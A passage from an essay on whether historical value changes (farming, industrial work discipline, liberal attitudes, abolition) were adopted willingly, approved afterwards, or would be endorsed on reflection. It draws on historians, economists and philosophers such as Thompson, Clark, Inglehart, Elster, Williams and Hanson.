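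*The White Indians of Colonial America* (Axtell 1975) collects accounts of colonists whom Native Americans had captured and adopted, and who later refused to go home. They spoke of affection, equality and freedom in their new communities. In 1764 Colonel Henry Bouquet forced the Shawnee and Delaware to hand over their captives. Some had to be tied up to stop them from running back, and several later escaped. Benjamin Franklin had already remarked that Native children brought up among colonists went back to their people when they could, while colonists who had lived with Native Americans soon tired of colonial life.

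These people had lived both ways of life and could compare them, which hardly any of the world's first farmers could do. But they weren't refusing to farm, since the Shawnee, the Delaware and the Seneca all grew maize, beans and squash. Mary Jemison was captured by raiders as a girl in the 1750s and spent the rest of her life among the Seneca, where she worked in the fields with the other women. She recalled that they had no master to drive them and could work at their own pace. Her case suggests that people were put off by the combination of farm work with bosses and strict rank, and that they could farm without much of either.

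The captives were also an unrepresentative sample. Captors preferred to adopt children and young women, who adapted most easily, and after some years these captives had husbands, children and friends they didn't want to leave. In *Crossing the Cultural Divide* (1980), Alden Vaughan and Daniel Richter counted captives from New England and found that only a small minority stayed with their Native captors for good. Axtell's stories show that some people who knew both societies strongly preferred the less hierarchical one, but they don't show that most people would have.

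### Which farming values pass the test?

Of the farming values, attachment to a settled home is the most likely to have been adopted willingly. Some foragers settled in places where they could have kept moving, long before anyone could have forced them to stay. Belief in household property is the next most likely, at least among the first farmers, though people who wanted to keep sharing may have had little choice once their neighbours stopped sharing.

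People may have changed what they did more than what they thought was right. At Çatalhöyük, a large Anatolian settlement of about 9,000 years ago, families kept their crops in private stores that were hard to reach, but displayed the remains of their hunts where visitors could see them. Bowles and Choi take the displays as a sign that the villagers still shared meat. The villagers seem to have kept the foragers' rule of sharing wild food and made a new rule that grain was private. Archaeological evidence of moral attitudes from this period is rarely more direct than this.

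There is much less reason to think that people willingly came to respect hard work. They worked more, but they could have resented it. Nobody knows what the first farm women thought about staying at home to grind grain, or whether they had a say in it. Belief in gods who punished wrongdoing mostly spread much later, so the first farmers can't have accepted it as part of taking up farming.

The case for willing adoption is weakest for reverence for rulers. Early farmers lived without states for thousands of years, and root-crop farmers in New Guinea never formed them. Where states appeared, they taxed, conscripted and enslaved people, and punished those who helped others escape. Some subjects surely came to believe in their kings, but by then many had no safe way to refuse. This matters for the precedent argument because deference to rank differs more from forager values than any other farming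 value does, and modern people would find it the hardest to take up again.

No evidence survives of the attitudes of most of the world's early farmers. The Danish foragers left shell heaps, tools and graves, and the farmers who replaced them left large stone tombs, but neither group left a written record of what they thought of the other.

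## Did people take up industrial values willingly?

Unlike the first farmers, factory workers left songs, court testimony, autobiographies and strike posters. For about the last fifty years, researchers have also surveyed people about their views on sex, religion and authority. The evidence on work differs from the evidence on private life because mill employers gave orders and fined workers who ignored them, while employers in Denmark did not fine couples over their views on divorce.

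### Living by the clock

Eighteenth-century craftsmen commonly took Monday off and jokingly called this "keeping Saint Monday". The historian E. P. Thompson (1967), in *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism*, found the custom among shoemakers, tailors, weavers, miners, potters and cutlers. Most were paid by the piece, so they could drink on Monday, gradually return to work on Tuesday and make up the time with very long days before the weekend. Thompson thought people alternated between idleness and intense work like this wherever they controlled their own time.

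Large employers tried to control their workers' time. Around 1700, the Crowley ironworks had a rule book of more than 100,000 words. A monitor recorded to the minute when each man came and went, and subtracted any time he spent smoking, singing, quarrelling or reading the news. Nobody could go by any clock but the monitor's. Some later mill owners went further. One worker testified that his master had confiscated the only watch among the workers because its owner had told the others the time. A former factory boy recalled that managers in Dundee often put the clocks forward in the morning and back at night.

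Preachers and reformers also urged the poor to be industrious. In 1755 a clergyman named Clayton told the poor of Manchester to get up early and stop wasting time watching other people's weddings and funerals. In 1770 William Temple proposed sending poor children to workhouses at age four and keeping them busy for at least twelve hours a day. He hoped they would get so used to constant work that they would find it "agreeable and entertaining". If his plan had succeeded, those children would have grown up approving of hard work, but their approval would not have shown that they took it up willingly.

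Thompson asked how much of this discipline employers imposed and how much workers adopted as their own. In his account, the first generation of workers learned from their employers that time mattered, the second campaigned for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for extra pay for overtime. By then, workers had accepted that an employer buys a person's time, and they fought over the terms. But many people who had known the older way of working had resisted the change.

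The old work habits weren't equally pleasant for everyone. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, women and children came in on Monday and Tuesday to prepare the work while the skilled men were often out drinking. From Wednesday to Saturday they all worked fourteen, and sometimes sixteen, hours a day. In a Sheffield song of the late eighteenth century, a cutler's wife finds him sitting by the fire with his pitcher on a Monday and curses him because her gown is half rotten. She might have preferred him to work regular factory hours.

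### Did workers pay employers to discipline them?

The economist Gregory Clark thinks the workers also benefited from factory discipline. In *Factory Discipline* (Clark 1994), he argues that they in effect hired capitalists to make them work harder, because they lacked the self-control to earn as much on their own. He goes through the calculations in a chapter for students with the same title (Clark 2003).

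Before the factories, many workers rented a machine in a workshop, came and went as they liked, and kept whatever they earned above the rent. Mill owners also paid many of their workers by the piece, yet they would lock out a weaver who was five minutes late. One possible reason is coordination, since a late worker may hold up everyone else. The other is coercion, in which strict rules made people work more than they otherwise would have. Clark tested the two theories against each other in four ways.

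| | If the purpose was coordination | If the purpose was coercion | What Clark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done per person | Unchanged | Higher | About a third higher |
| Employer's savings | Smaller stocks and shorter opening hours | More output from each machine | Coordination saved only about 3 per cent of wages |
| Fines for lateness | Equal to the cost of lateness | Greater than the cost | Typically two hours' pay for five minutes |
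| Where discipline prevailed | Work with many stages | Work with expensive machinery | Cotton mills, but not potteries |

For the first test, Clark compared people who used the same techniques inside and outside factories. Factories paid about 17 per cent more per piece, but their workers earned about 60 per cent more each week, so they must have made about 37 per cent more pieces (1.6 ÷ 1.17 ≈ 1.37).

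For the second, he imagined two weaving mills. In one, everyone works the same eleven hours a day. The other opens for just over thirteen hours and lets people come and go, provided they finish the same amount of work by the end of the week. The second mill pays for more coal, more supervision and larger stocks of half-finished cloth, but this adds only about 3 per cent to its wage bill. Avoiding that cost saves too little to explain why a strict mill could afford to pay 17 per cent more per piece, but getting more cloth out of each expensive loom can explain it.

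The potteries best illustrate the fourth test. A single item of earthenware could pass through 29 pairs of hands, so if coordination had been the reason for discipline, potters should have worked under very strict rules. But they used little machinery, and as late as 1931 a potter reported that they had no set time for starting or stopping.

It is still unclear why workers would need an employer to make them work harder, since those who wanted more money could have done so in the relaxed mill. Clark suggests that workers were like dieters. Starting five minutes late makes no noticeable difference to a week's wages, and neither do the next five minutes, so people keep putting off work and end up earning less than they wanted. A gate locked against latecomers would prevent this. Clark admits that this explanation is speculative.

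The higher piece rate partly supports Clark, since it suggests that mill owners had to attract workers rather than command them. But people don't demand extra money to put up with something they value. The workers Clark describes took the job for the wage and went on disliking the rules. Even if they entered the mill willingly, it doesn't follow that they willingly took up its values.

They also had fewer alternatives than his account suggests. In 1838, a Manchester cotton worker had at least a hundred potential employers within walking distance, so she could leave a bad one. But by mid-century all the textile mills had fixed hours and strict rules, and power looms had reduced what people could earn by weaving at home. Thompson adds that in the countryside, enclosure and a surplus of labour left many people to choose between stricter work and partial employment topped up by poor relief.

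The law also favored employers. Until 1875, a British worker who left a job before the contract ended could go to prison. In *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013), Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that these prosecutions became more common when demand for textiles, iron and coal was high, which is when workers could most easily have found better jobs. After Parliament abolished the penalties, wages rose more in counties where prosecutions had been more common. Even the potters, whom Clark treats as free, faced fines or prison in 1853 and 1854 for missing work, often on Mondays and Tuesdays, but they continued to keep Saint Monday.

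Many of the first factory workers were too young to bargain. Galbi (1997), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor*, argues that the early English cotton mills employed mostly children because adults who had never worked in a factory were relatively unproductive there. Parents usually decided for the children, or parish officials did if the children were paupers or orphans. The share of children fell later, as the industry grew and more adults had factory experience. Clark's bargain describes these adults better than the children who came first, but many of the adults had probably started factory work as children.

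### How much longer did people work?

*The Longest Years* (Voth 2001) uses criminal trials in London and the north of England to estimate working hours. Witnesses often said what they had been doing at the time of a crime, which gives a rough sample of how people spent their days. After adjusting for the hours at which crimes occurred, Voth found that about 42 per cent of the men were at work in 1760 and about 54 per cent in 1830. The resulting estimates are 2,576 hours a year in 1760, 3,328 in 1800 and 3,356 in 1830.

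The rise from 1760 to 1830 is 780 hours, or 30 per cent. (Voth gives it as 23 per cent, apparently by dividing by the later figure.) The margin of error is wide, from 138 to 1,422 hours. The method probably also exaggerates how much people worked, because a shopkeeper who sees a thief is usually at work. A constant bias wouldn't affect the trend. But the trend may not apply to everyone, since the same kind of records show only a slight rise in paid work among London women.

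Factory discipline can't explain much of the increase in working hours. In Voth's breakdown by sector, hours rose in farming, trade and services but stagnated or fell in manufacturing, though he had only a few dozen witnesses for some of these figures. Few Londoners at the time worked in anything like a cotton mill, yet an earlier study, *Time Use in Eighteenth-Century London* (Voth 1997), found that between 1750 and 1800 they began to work on Mondays and on most of the old holidays, while their working day stayed at about eleven hours.

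Voth thinks people gave up free days mainly to buy the cheap and fashionable goods that had become plentiful. If he is right, they took up industrial values willingly. But he attributes part of the increase in work to pay buying less, and wages were stagnant or falling at the time. A weaver who gave up his Mondays to buy a teapot could have chosen not to, but one who gave them up because bread cost more had no tolerable alternative. Consumption per person grew by 0.38 per cent a year from 1760 to 1831, but by only about 0.04 or 0.05 per cent once Voth subtracted the value of the lost leisure.

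### Schools, taxes and forced labour

Governments also tried to shape people's values directly. In *Raised to Obey* (2024), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues that states set up mass schooling mainly to produce obedient citizens. Her earlier study of 109 countries, *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), found that state-controlled primary schooling typically appeared about a century before democracy. In three-quarters of the countries that became democracies, most people had access to it before democratization. In *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), she found that civil wars in Europe and Latin America often led governments to expand primary schooling. After Chile's 1859 civil war, the government concentrated this expansion in provinces that had rebelled.

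This is good evidence of what rulers wanted but weaker evidence of what pupils learned, and the rulers Paglayan described were more worried about revolts than about staffing factories. The timing is also wrong for England, the first industrial country, which made schooling compulsory only in 1880, a century after the early cotton mills. Before that, its Sunday schools had taught punctuality and drill. Thompson reports that pupils in York's Methodist Sunday schools rose, turned and walked to their places at three motions of the superintendent's hand.

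Many parents wanted their children to learn to read without being subjected to strict discipline. Philip Gardner shows in *The Lost Elementary Schools of Victorian England* (1984) that large numbers of working-class families paid for small private schools, often in a neighbour's house, even when a cheaper church school was available. The private schools were less strict about attendance and clean clothes. Like Clark's mill workers, these parents wanted what a modern institution could give them without necessarily admiring its discipline.

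Force was much more common in the colonies. In Kenya, British officials demanded a hut tax in cash, which pushed many men to work for wages on settlers' farms. In 1894, the Cape Colony introduced a ten-shilling tax on certain African men who hadn't worked outside their district for three months of the year. The French ordered people to work. Marlous van Waijenburg (2018) estimates in *Financing the African Colonial State* that unpaid labour was one of the largest resources of France's early African colonies, though it hardly appeared in their budgets. France didn't abolish forced labour in its colonies until 1946.

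The Soviet Union also enforced industrial discipline, without capitalists or colonists. A 1940 law made it a crime to be more than twenty minutes late for work without a good reason. The usual sentence was up to six months of corrective labour, normally served at the same workplace for reduced pay.

But some Africans sought wages before any colonial government taxed them. Peter Delius describes in *The Land Belongs to Us* (1983) how Pedi men from what is now northern South Africa walked hundreds of miles to work in the diamond mines at Kimberley. They went partly to earn money for guns, which the Pedi hoped would keep them independent. Polly Hill shows in *The Migrant Cocoa-Farmers of Southern Ghana* (1963) that farmers in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, bought land and planted cocoa on their own initiative. Both groups joined a modern economy willingly, but the Pedi did so partly to protect an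 older way of life.

### Why did people move to the towns?

Manchester's population roughly quadrupled in the first half of the nineteenth century. Nobody moved people there by force, and the migrants knew something about conditions, since relatives wrote home or came back to visit. They went even though the towns were deadly. Around 1840, a baby born in Manchester could expect to live less than thirty years, compared with about forty in England as a whole.

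Emma Griffin argues in *Liberty's Dawn* (2013) that industrialization left many working people better off. She read more than 350 of their autobiographies, in which many of the men remembered steadier work, higher wages and greater independence from masters and parents. Some had grown up in villages where there was never enough work, and they were less nostalgic for irregular hours than the historian E. P. Thompson was.

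People who write autobiographies have often done better than their neighbours, and few of these authors were women. Jane Humphries used more than 600 working men's autobiographies in *Childhood and Child Labour in the British Industrial Revolution* (2010), and her findings are darker. She found that child labour became more common in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, and that boys started work younger. The two books are compatible, since a man who was miserable working in a mill as a child could still have been glad of the wages as an adult.

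Migration is better evidence than Clark's piece rates that people wanted what industry offered. But migrants got wages, company and freedom from the squire along with factory discipline, so their moving doesn't show that they wanted the discipline itself. Workers later used their growing bargaining power to cut their hours, which suggests that they had never much liked it.

### Wealth, security and liberal attitudes

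The main evidence on private life is the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981. He and Christian Welzel summarise its findings in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005). As countries industrialise, people tend to become more secular. When services replace factories and most people feel secure, they put more weight on personal freedom. They become more tolerant of divorce and homosexuality and more supportive of equality between men and women.

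A country's values depend on more than its income. Americans are much more religious than you would expect from their wealth. Many people in formerly communist countries are secular but value personal freedom less. Japan and Sweden are both rich, but Japan is less liberal about private life. Inglehart and Welzel think that a country's religious and political history keeps affecting its values long after its economy has changed.

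Inglehart began with a simpler test in 1970, when interviewers in six western European countries asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government and protecting free speech. He called people materialists if they chose the first two and postmaterialists if they chose the last two. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one overall, and by far more among the old. Among people born after the Second World War, the two groups were about equal.

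He explained this with two hypotheses. The first is that people want most what is in short supply, so those who lack food and safety care most about order and prices. The second is that people form their basic values while growing up and mostly keep them. A woman who went hungry as a girl in 1944 might still have chosen order and low prices in 1990, when she owned a house and a car. By about 2000 the two groups were roughly equal in size across the whole population, mainly because older materialists had died.

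### Did people change their minds, or did the young replace the old?

Hanson claims in *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems* that mostly the same people changed their values as they got richer. Inglehart's theory conflicts with this, because it implies that mostly their children held different values.

To decide between these views, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) did this in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*. They used 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which put them to the same Americans three times over four years. Their model predicts someone's third answer from the first two:

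y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three answers, α is a constant, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the last one. The key number is φ, the relative weight of the second answer. Suppose a man opposes legal abortion in 2006 and supports it in 2008. If he really changed his mind, his 2008 answer should predict his 2010 answer better than his 2006 answer does, and φ should be close to 1. If he has a settled view and sometimes answers carelessly, both earlier answers should predict the last one equally well, and φ should be close to a half.

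For most questions, the results looked more like settled views. Much of the apparent change was temporary or was error in the answers. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and on prominent public issues. A study covering only four years could miss very slow changes in views, but the results fit Inglehart's account much better than Hanson's.

Attitudes to homosexuality are the main exception. About one American in nine supported same-sex marriage in 1988, compared with about two in three in 2018. Support rose too fast for the deaths of older people to explain it, and Kiley and Vaisey found signs that people really updated their views on gay rights. Dawn Baunach's *Changing Same-Sex Marriage Attitudes in America from 1988 through 2010* (2012) found that change within generations contributed more to the rise than the arrival of new ones.

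These people held the old value and gave it up, often after a friend or a child had come out to them. They could have kept it and still had plenty of neighbours who agreed with them. This seems as clear a case of willing adoption as any. But some may have changed only what they told interviewers. Inglehart, Eduard Ponarin and Ronald C. Inglehart (2017) argue in *Cultural Change, Slow and Fast* that once tolerance becomes the majority view, the pressure to conform starts to favour it.

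Same-sex marriage is a weaker case for Hanson's theory that wealth changes values, because support for it kept growing through the recession that began in 2007, while many Americans were getting poorer. He could reply that values depend on how rich people were as children, which would fit Inglehart's data. But then getting richer would mostly change the next generation's values, rather than those of the people who got richer.

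Turnover between generations still counts as conversion, but it makes premise 3, that people accepted the change, harder to defend. A grandmother who disapproves of divorce until she dies hasn't accepted the change, and her granddaughter, who never held the old value, had nothing to give up. Nobody forced either of them, but in many families no one willingly moved from the old view to the new.

Political values sometimes followed institutions that an outside power had imposed. The Allies required West Germany to become a democracy after 1945. For *The Civic Culture* (1963), Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba asked people in 1959 what they were proud of in their country. Among West Germans, 7 per cent mentioned their political system, compared with 85 per cent of Americans. By 1978, after two more decades of peace and prosperity, the German figure had reached about 31 per cent. Most West Germans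 came to value democracy sincerely, but by then they had lived under it for years.

### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

The abolition of slavery is the hardest case for premise 2, that economic competition drove the changes. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined and its industrialists came to prefer free trade. On this view, the moral campaign succeeded because slavery had lost its economic importance.

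Seymour Drescher rejected this in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain killed off a thriving business. He showed that the slave colonies' share of British trade was at least as large when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 as it had been decades earlier. Britain had also just captured fertile land in Trinidad and Guiana, and planters wanted slaves to clear it. Drescher emphasised public opinion instead. More than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the trade in the winter of 1787–88, although the town's mills used slave-grown cotton and its merchants sold cloth to slave traders.

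The later costs also support him. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation in the 1830s, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. That estimate includes the higher price of sugar and the loss of trade to countries that kept slaves.

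David Beck Ryden revived part of Williams's argument in *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009). By 1807 planters had produced far more sugar than they could sell at a profit, and many were close to ruin, so a ban on importing more slaves seemed less damaging than it would have a decade earlier. In *The Problem of Slavery in the Age of Revolution* (1975), David Brion Davis argued that attacking slavery overseas appealed to Britain's elite partly because it made wage labour at home look free by comparison.

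Ryden's evidence helps to explain why the vote succeeded in 1807, but a few bad years for sugar can't explain sixty years of expensive naval patrols. Davis's theory is harder to test, since it can be true of the elite without explaining why hundreds of thousands of ordinary people signed petitions. Industry probably did help in other ways, since it created towns where campaigners could organise and made Britain rich enough to bear the cost. This explanation relies on wealth and communication, and doesn't require slave economies to have lost a competition.

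Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman showed in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that slavery in the United States was highly profitable on the eve of the Civil War. It had grown because of demand for cotton from industrial mills, and it ended because the South lost the war. The former slaveholding states soon passed laws that forced many freed people back to work for white employers, so the defeat hadn't changed most owners' minds about slavery.

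Slaves had never needed persuading, and in Haiti they ended slavery by revolution. The willing converts were mainly people who neither owned slaves nor were enslaved, such as the cotton workers and shopkeepers who signed the petitions. Some also gave up sugar. They had grown up in a country that took slavery for granted, but they heard arguments against it and changed their views, sometimes against their own economic interest.

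### Where people were willing

The case for willing adoption is strongest for attitudes to sex, marriage and religion. Most people in rich democracies could have kept the old values, as groups like the Amish did. But much of the change came from children who had never shared their grandparents' views, and some governments, such as the Soviet Union's, used force against religion.

Not everyone accepted political equality or the end of slavery willingly. Workers and women campaigned for the vote, and enslaved people sought their freedom, but many of the people who lost power as a result gave way only under pressure. Rulers and slave owners held the old values most strongly and were the least willing to change.

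The argument for acceptance is weakest when it comes to work. People willingly took up wages, town life and shop goods. Many put up with factory discipline to get them, but others had little choice, especially children, colonial subjects and workers who faced prison for leaving. Later generations found regular hours normal, but unions kept trying to shorten them, and few people rich enough to stop working choose to keep a factory timetable.

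## Does it count if people approved only afterwards, or would have on reflection?

Hardly anyone can have agreed in advance to how farming or industry changed their descendants' values, because nobody foresaw the changes. Hanson thinks most people would have refused if they had. Drawing on four decades among futurists and their audiences, he writes in Overcoming Bias that most people are vaguely hopeful about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, as he did in *The Age of Em*. Then they become deeply uncomfortable. Believing that it's only science fiction usually calms them.

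If he is right, people with the old values would have said no, so the problem is more than a lack of records showing prior consent. A defender of the precedent argument then can't describe history as a series of bargains between people of one era and the next. Those people also didn't know what change was coming, which makes them an awkward precedent for readers who have just had the next change explained to them at length.

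Hanson's evidence comes from modern audiences, though, and some people in the past might have been readier to agree. A commenter on a review of Morris cites the biblical story in which the Israelites ask the prophet Samuel for a king. Samuel warns them that a king will take their sons for his chariots, their daughters for his kitchens, the best of their fields and a tenth of their grain, and make them his slaves. They insist anyway, because they want to be like other nations and have someone lead them in battle. The story isn't a record of a vote, and it was probably written long after Israel had kings. But its writers evidently found it believable that farmers who knew the harms of hierarchy would still accept it in return for protection.

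In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different problem, that people may be unable to know what they are agreeing to. Some experiences teach you something you couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what you care about. Her imaginary example is becoming a vampire. All your friends who have done it say that it's wonderful and that they would never go back, but they are judging by a vampire's tastes. Her main real example is having a first child. She argues that you can't make such choices by working out how much you would enjoy each outcome, and suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

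That suggestion doesn't help a forager who is thinking about farming, since his great-grandchildren would be the ones to find out. But he may not need it. He can understand handing over a tenth of his food or being whipped for insolence without having lived in a kingdom, and patients validly consent to operations without knowing exactly how they will feel. Paul's argument shows that prior consent to a change in values could never have been complete, but such consent could still have been good enough to count if anyone had been in a position to ask for it.

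### Why later approval is easy to get

Later approval is much easier to find than approval beforehand, but people would probably give it after almost any change. As Carlsmith explains in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, a mind judges the process that created it by the values it ended up with, and a process that produced different values would usually have led to less of what it wants. So his imagined beings who want as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had interfered.

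He mentions in a footnote that people alive today may also be glad of how history went because they would not exist if it had gone even slightly differently. A woman whose great-grandparents met in a cotton mill may be glad that cotton mills existed, but this has nothing to do with whether the mills improved anyone's values.

A small calculation shows how little we learn from approval of this kind. Suppose that 95 per cent of people approve of the values they grew up with if the change that produced those values was good, and 90 per cent approve if it was bad. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the change was good, and then hears one person approve of it, should raise that chance to

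0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Asking a thousand more people wouldn't help much, because they all learned their values from the same culture.

One possible reply is that people in many cultures now approve of roughly the same modern values. Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) discusses a similar argument, that this convergence is a sign of moral truth. In the post's dialogue, a character named Berenice points out that important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties. Nobody concludes that ties are the objectively correct clothing, because these countries didn't arrive at them independently, and the same is true of their values.

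Approval is better evidence when people can withhold it. Some people raised in strict sects come to condemn what their parents taught them, so people don't always approve of the way they were brought up. Modern people also don't approve of everything industry brought. Almost all of them approve of the abolition of slavery, but many complain about long hours and loneliness. Since the same upbringing produced both reactions, the difference gives some reason to think people are judging the changes and not just endorsing whatever they grew up with.

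### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster uses the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to what is available. Elster contrasts the fox, which stops wanting the grapes without deciding to, with a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less.

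He also contrasts it with learning. Someone who has tried both town and country and learned that the town suits her will still prefer it after she has to move back to her village. If her preference switches to the village once she is back, she has only got used to each place, and her contentment is poor evidence that either is better.

Elster's example is the Industrial Revolution. Villagers may have been content before it because they had never expected anything more. Industry could have made them richer and also more frustrated, if their hopes rose faster than their wages. A historian who compared only how satisfied people were before and after might conclude that the change was bad for them. Elster thinks such comparisons can't settle whether it was, because they don't distinguish resigned contentment from other kinds.

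The economist Amartya Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) describes a case from a farming society. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect little and not to complain, not because they were healthier. If people can adapt to poor health, they can surely adapt to low rank, so a farm wife's approval of her place in the household is weak evidence that the place was a good one.

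Events in England suggest that some peasants' deference was adaptive. After the Black Death of 1348 and 1349, labour was scarce, so a peasant who disliked his lord had a better chance of finding another. In 1381 large numbers of people revolted, and the priest John Ball asked who had been the gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun. But the rebels still declared their loyalty to King Richard, so they kept some respect for rank even after their prospects had improved.

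Modern attitudes to work are harder to classify. Most people have to work, so it would be convenient to believe that work is good for them. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) came close to testing this in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, which followed Swedish lottery winners. For every million kronor they won, they earned only about 11,000 kronor less per year. Most prizes were too small to retire on, so this doesn't show what people would do if they didn't have to work. Still, one might have expected a larger drop if the winners had been pretending to themselves that they liked their jobs.

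### Learning that power produced the belief

Someone can also examine where her own approval came from. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test of this kind in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) for cases where a weaker group believes that a stronger group is entitled to its position. Under this test, the weaker group's acceptance does nothing to justify the arrangement if its members would give up the belief once they understood that they held it only because the stronger group's power had led them to.

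Williams's test picks out beliefs whose only support is that someone with power taught them. He thinks that being taught by someone with power doesn't by itself make a belief false. Teachers have power over children, for example, but a child who learns arithmetic from them has no reason to doubt her sums, since she can check them herself.

The belief that some people are born to rule and others to obey is a good farmer value to test this on. Suppose a villager believes that the gods chose the king, because the priests say so. She then learns that the king pays the priests and punishes anyone who contradicts them, so their word is no longer a good reason to believe that the gods chose him. She may still think a king is useful against bandits, but that would be a reason to obey anyone strong enough to keep them away, whether or not he was born to rule.

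Morris would object that peasants believed in hierarchy because they could see by common sense that it worked. The reviewer of Morris disagrees, and thinks farming societies did better if they "brainwashed" their members into accepting hierarchy sincerely. Even if Morris is right about what peasants noticed, that gives little support to their belief in hierarchy. Peasants were often better off obeying because rulers punished disobedience, so seeing that obedience worked taught them very little about whether the ruler had a right to his power.

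One industrial value is the belief that people should be punctual and that idleness is shameful. Employers and preachers worked hard to spread this belief, and William Temple's plan to put four-year-olds to work was an attempt to instill it by habit. A modern nurse who reads about Temple will probably still think she ought to be on time, because she can see for herself that a colleague can't go home until she arrives. The belief in punctuality therefore passes the test, but the shame of idleness looks doubtful, because she may begin to wonder why a person with enough to live on should be ashamed of doing nothing all day.

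One weakness of Williams's test is that people may use the belief being tested to judge its history. A devout villager could say that she naturally learned about the king from priests, since the gods don't speak to villagers directly. The test works only if she sets the belief aside while she asks where it came from, and people who think it wicked to question authority may refuse to do that. We also can't try the test on the dead, so we can only guess whether a real peasant would have passed.

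### Would past people have come round?

Approval on reflection is the kind of acceptance that takes the most imagination to judge. Hanson has argued about it with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Lantz paraphrases their conversation, so the account is more reliable on their positions than on their exact words.

Mowshowitz grants that some people in the past, especially very religious ones, would have thought our world terrible. But he thinks an average ancient Greek or Egyptian who arrived here would get over the shock and see a lot of good. Hanson suggests separating what we can do from what we value, since an ancient visitor would unsurprisingly like our medicine and houses. Mowshowitz accepts the distinction and expects the visitor's first reaction to our values to be mixed. He thinks most past people would endorse most of those values after reflection, including the rejection of slavery.

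Hanson replies with a list of things that would offend them. We no longer worship their gods or respect their family lines. We don't defer to our elders, and we talk back to people in authority. We are self-indulgent and promiscuous, and put romance ahead of duty to the family. Many of them would also dislike the way we command and destroy nature.

Mowshowitz answers that most of the old attitudes on the list were ways of keeping order and prosperity. A Greek who sacrificed to Apollo expected something in return, and would be content to stop once he saw that people prosper without Apollo. Hanson responds that the people who held these attitudes did not think of them as useful. In their view, a man honoured his ancestors because he owed it to them. Hanson adds that argument does little to change values, and that people mostly go along with the world around them.

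Carlsmith partly agrees with Mowshowitz. He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be by our values on reflection, even leaving aside our wealth. He doesn't argue for this at length, and he acknowledges that people may disagree about which ways of changing one's mind are rational, as well as about what the Greeks would do.

The dispute seems to be mainly about what counts as reflection. "Reflection" could mean correcting someone's factual mistakes, giving him arguments to think through, or letting him live among us for ten years. Mowshowitz's visitor gets all three. Hanson says in the same conversation that people might come to approve of most strange futures if they had time to adapt, though they reject the same futures when they hear them described. So the two men may largely agree about what would happen to the visitor, but they disagree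 about whether it would count as reflection.

If an ancient Greek came to approve of our values after living among us for ten years, that probably shouldn't count by itself. Colonial children adopted by Native Americans often came to love their new way of life, and a modern person who spent ten years in ancient Athens might get used to having slaves. A fairer experiment would have both Greeks and modern people study both societies thoroughly. If the Greeks came to prefer our values but the modern people didn't come to prefer Greek ones, that would be some evidence that reflection favours ours. Nobody can run this experiment, because although modern historians have studied ancient Greece, no ancient Greek could study our society.

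Hanson may be right that arguments seldom change a society's values, but this point is weaker than it looks. Reflective approval concerns what people would conclude if they were well informed and reasoned well, and most people in most eras haven't had much chance of either. If he's right, we can't assume that the values societies ended up with are the ones people would have chosen on reflection, though they might be.

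Philosophers disagree about whether good reasoning would lead everyone to want the same things. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that claims about what we have reason to do are claims about what all of us would want if we were fully rational. On that view, if the ancient Greeks had the same reasons as we do, then they and we would want the same things done in the same circumstances if we all reasoned perfectly. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, he says that his old account of how reason can criticise our basic desires was wrong, though he thinks the nature of agency offers a more promising one. Followers of David Hume doubt that any such account works. If they are right, two people with different basic desires could reason faultlessly and never agree.

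### Aristotle on slavery

Carlsmith describes, but doesn't endorse, a traditional answer that Aristotle would come to agree with us about slavery. We can check this against what Aristotle wrote, because he is one of the few ancient defenders of slavery whose reasoning survives in any detail.

In the first book of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues roughly as follows.

1. Anyone who cannot deliberate for himself is better off under the direction of someone who can.
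2. Some people lack the ability to deliberate, though they can follow another person's reasoning.
3. So slavery is just and beneficial for those people.

Aristotle admits that some Greeks disagreed with him and held that slavery rested only on law and force. The orator Alcidamas, active a generation earlier, said that nature had made nobody a slave. Aristotle also admits that soldiers sometimes capture people who are not slaves by nature, and he doesn't defend keeping them enslaved.

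His second premise is factual and false, and the evidence against it was close at hand. Pasion, an enslaved man in Athens, showed that he could deliberate by doing so well in banking that he gained his freedom and then control of the bank. Morris says he bought both, while other accounts say his owners freed him as a reward. Athens eventually made him a citizen. Pasion died only a few years before Aristotle arrived in the city, and his son was prominent in the law courts while Aristotle was living there.

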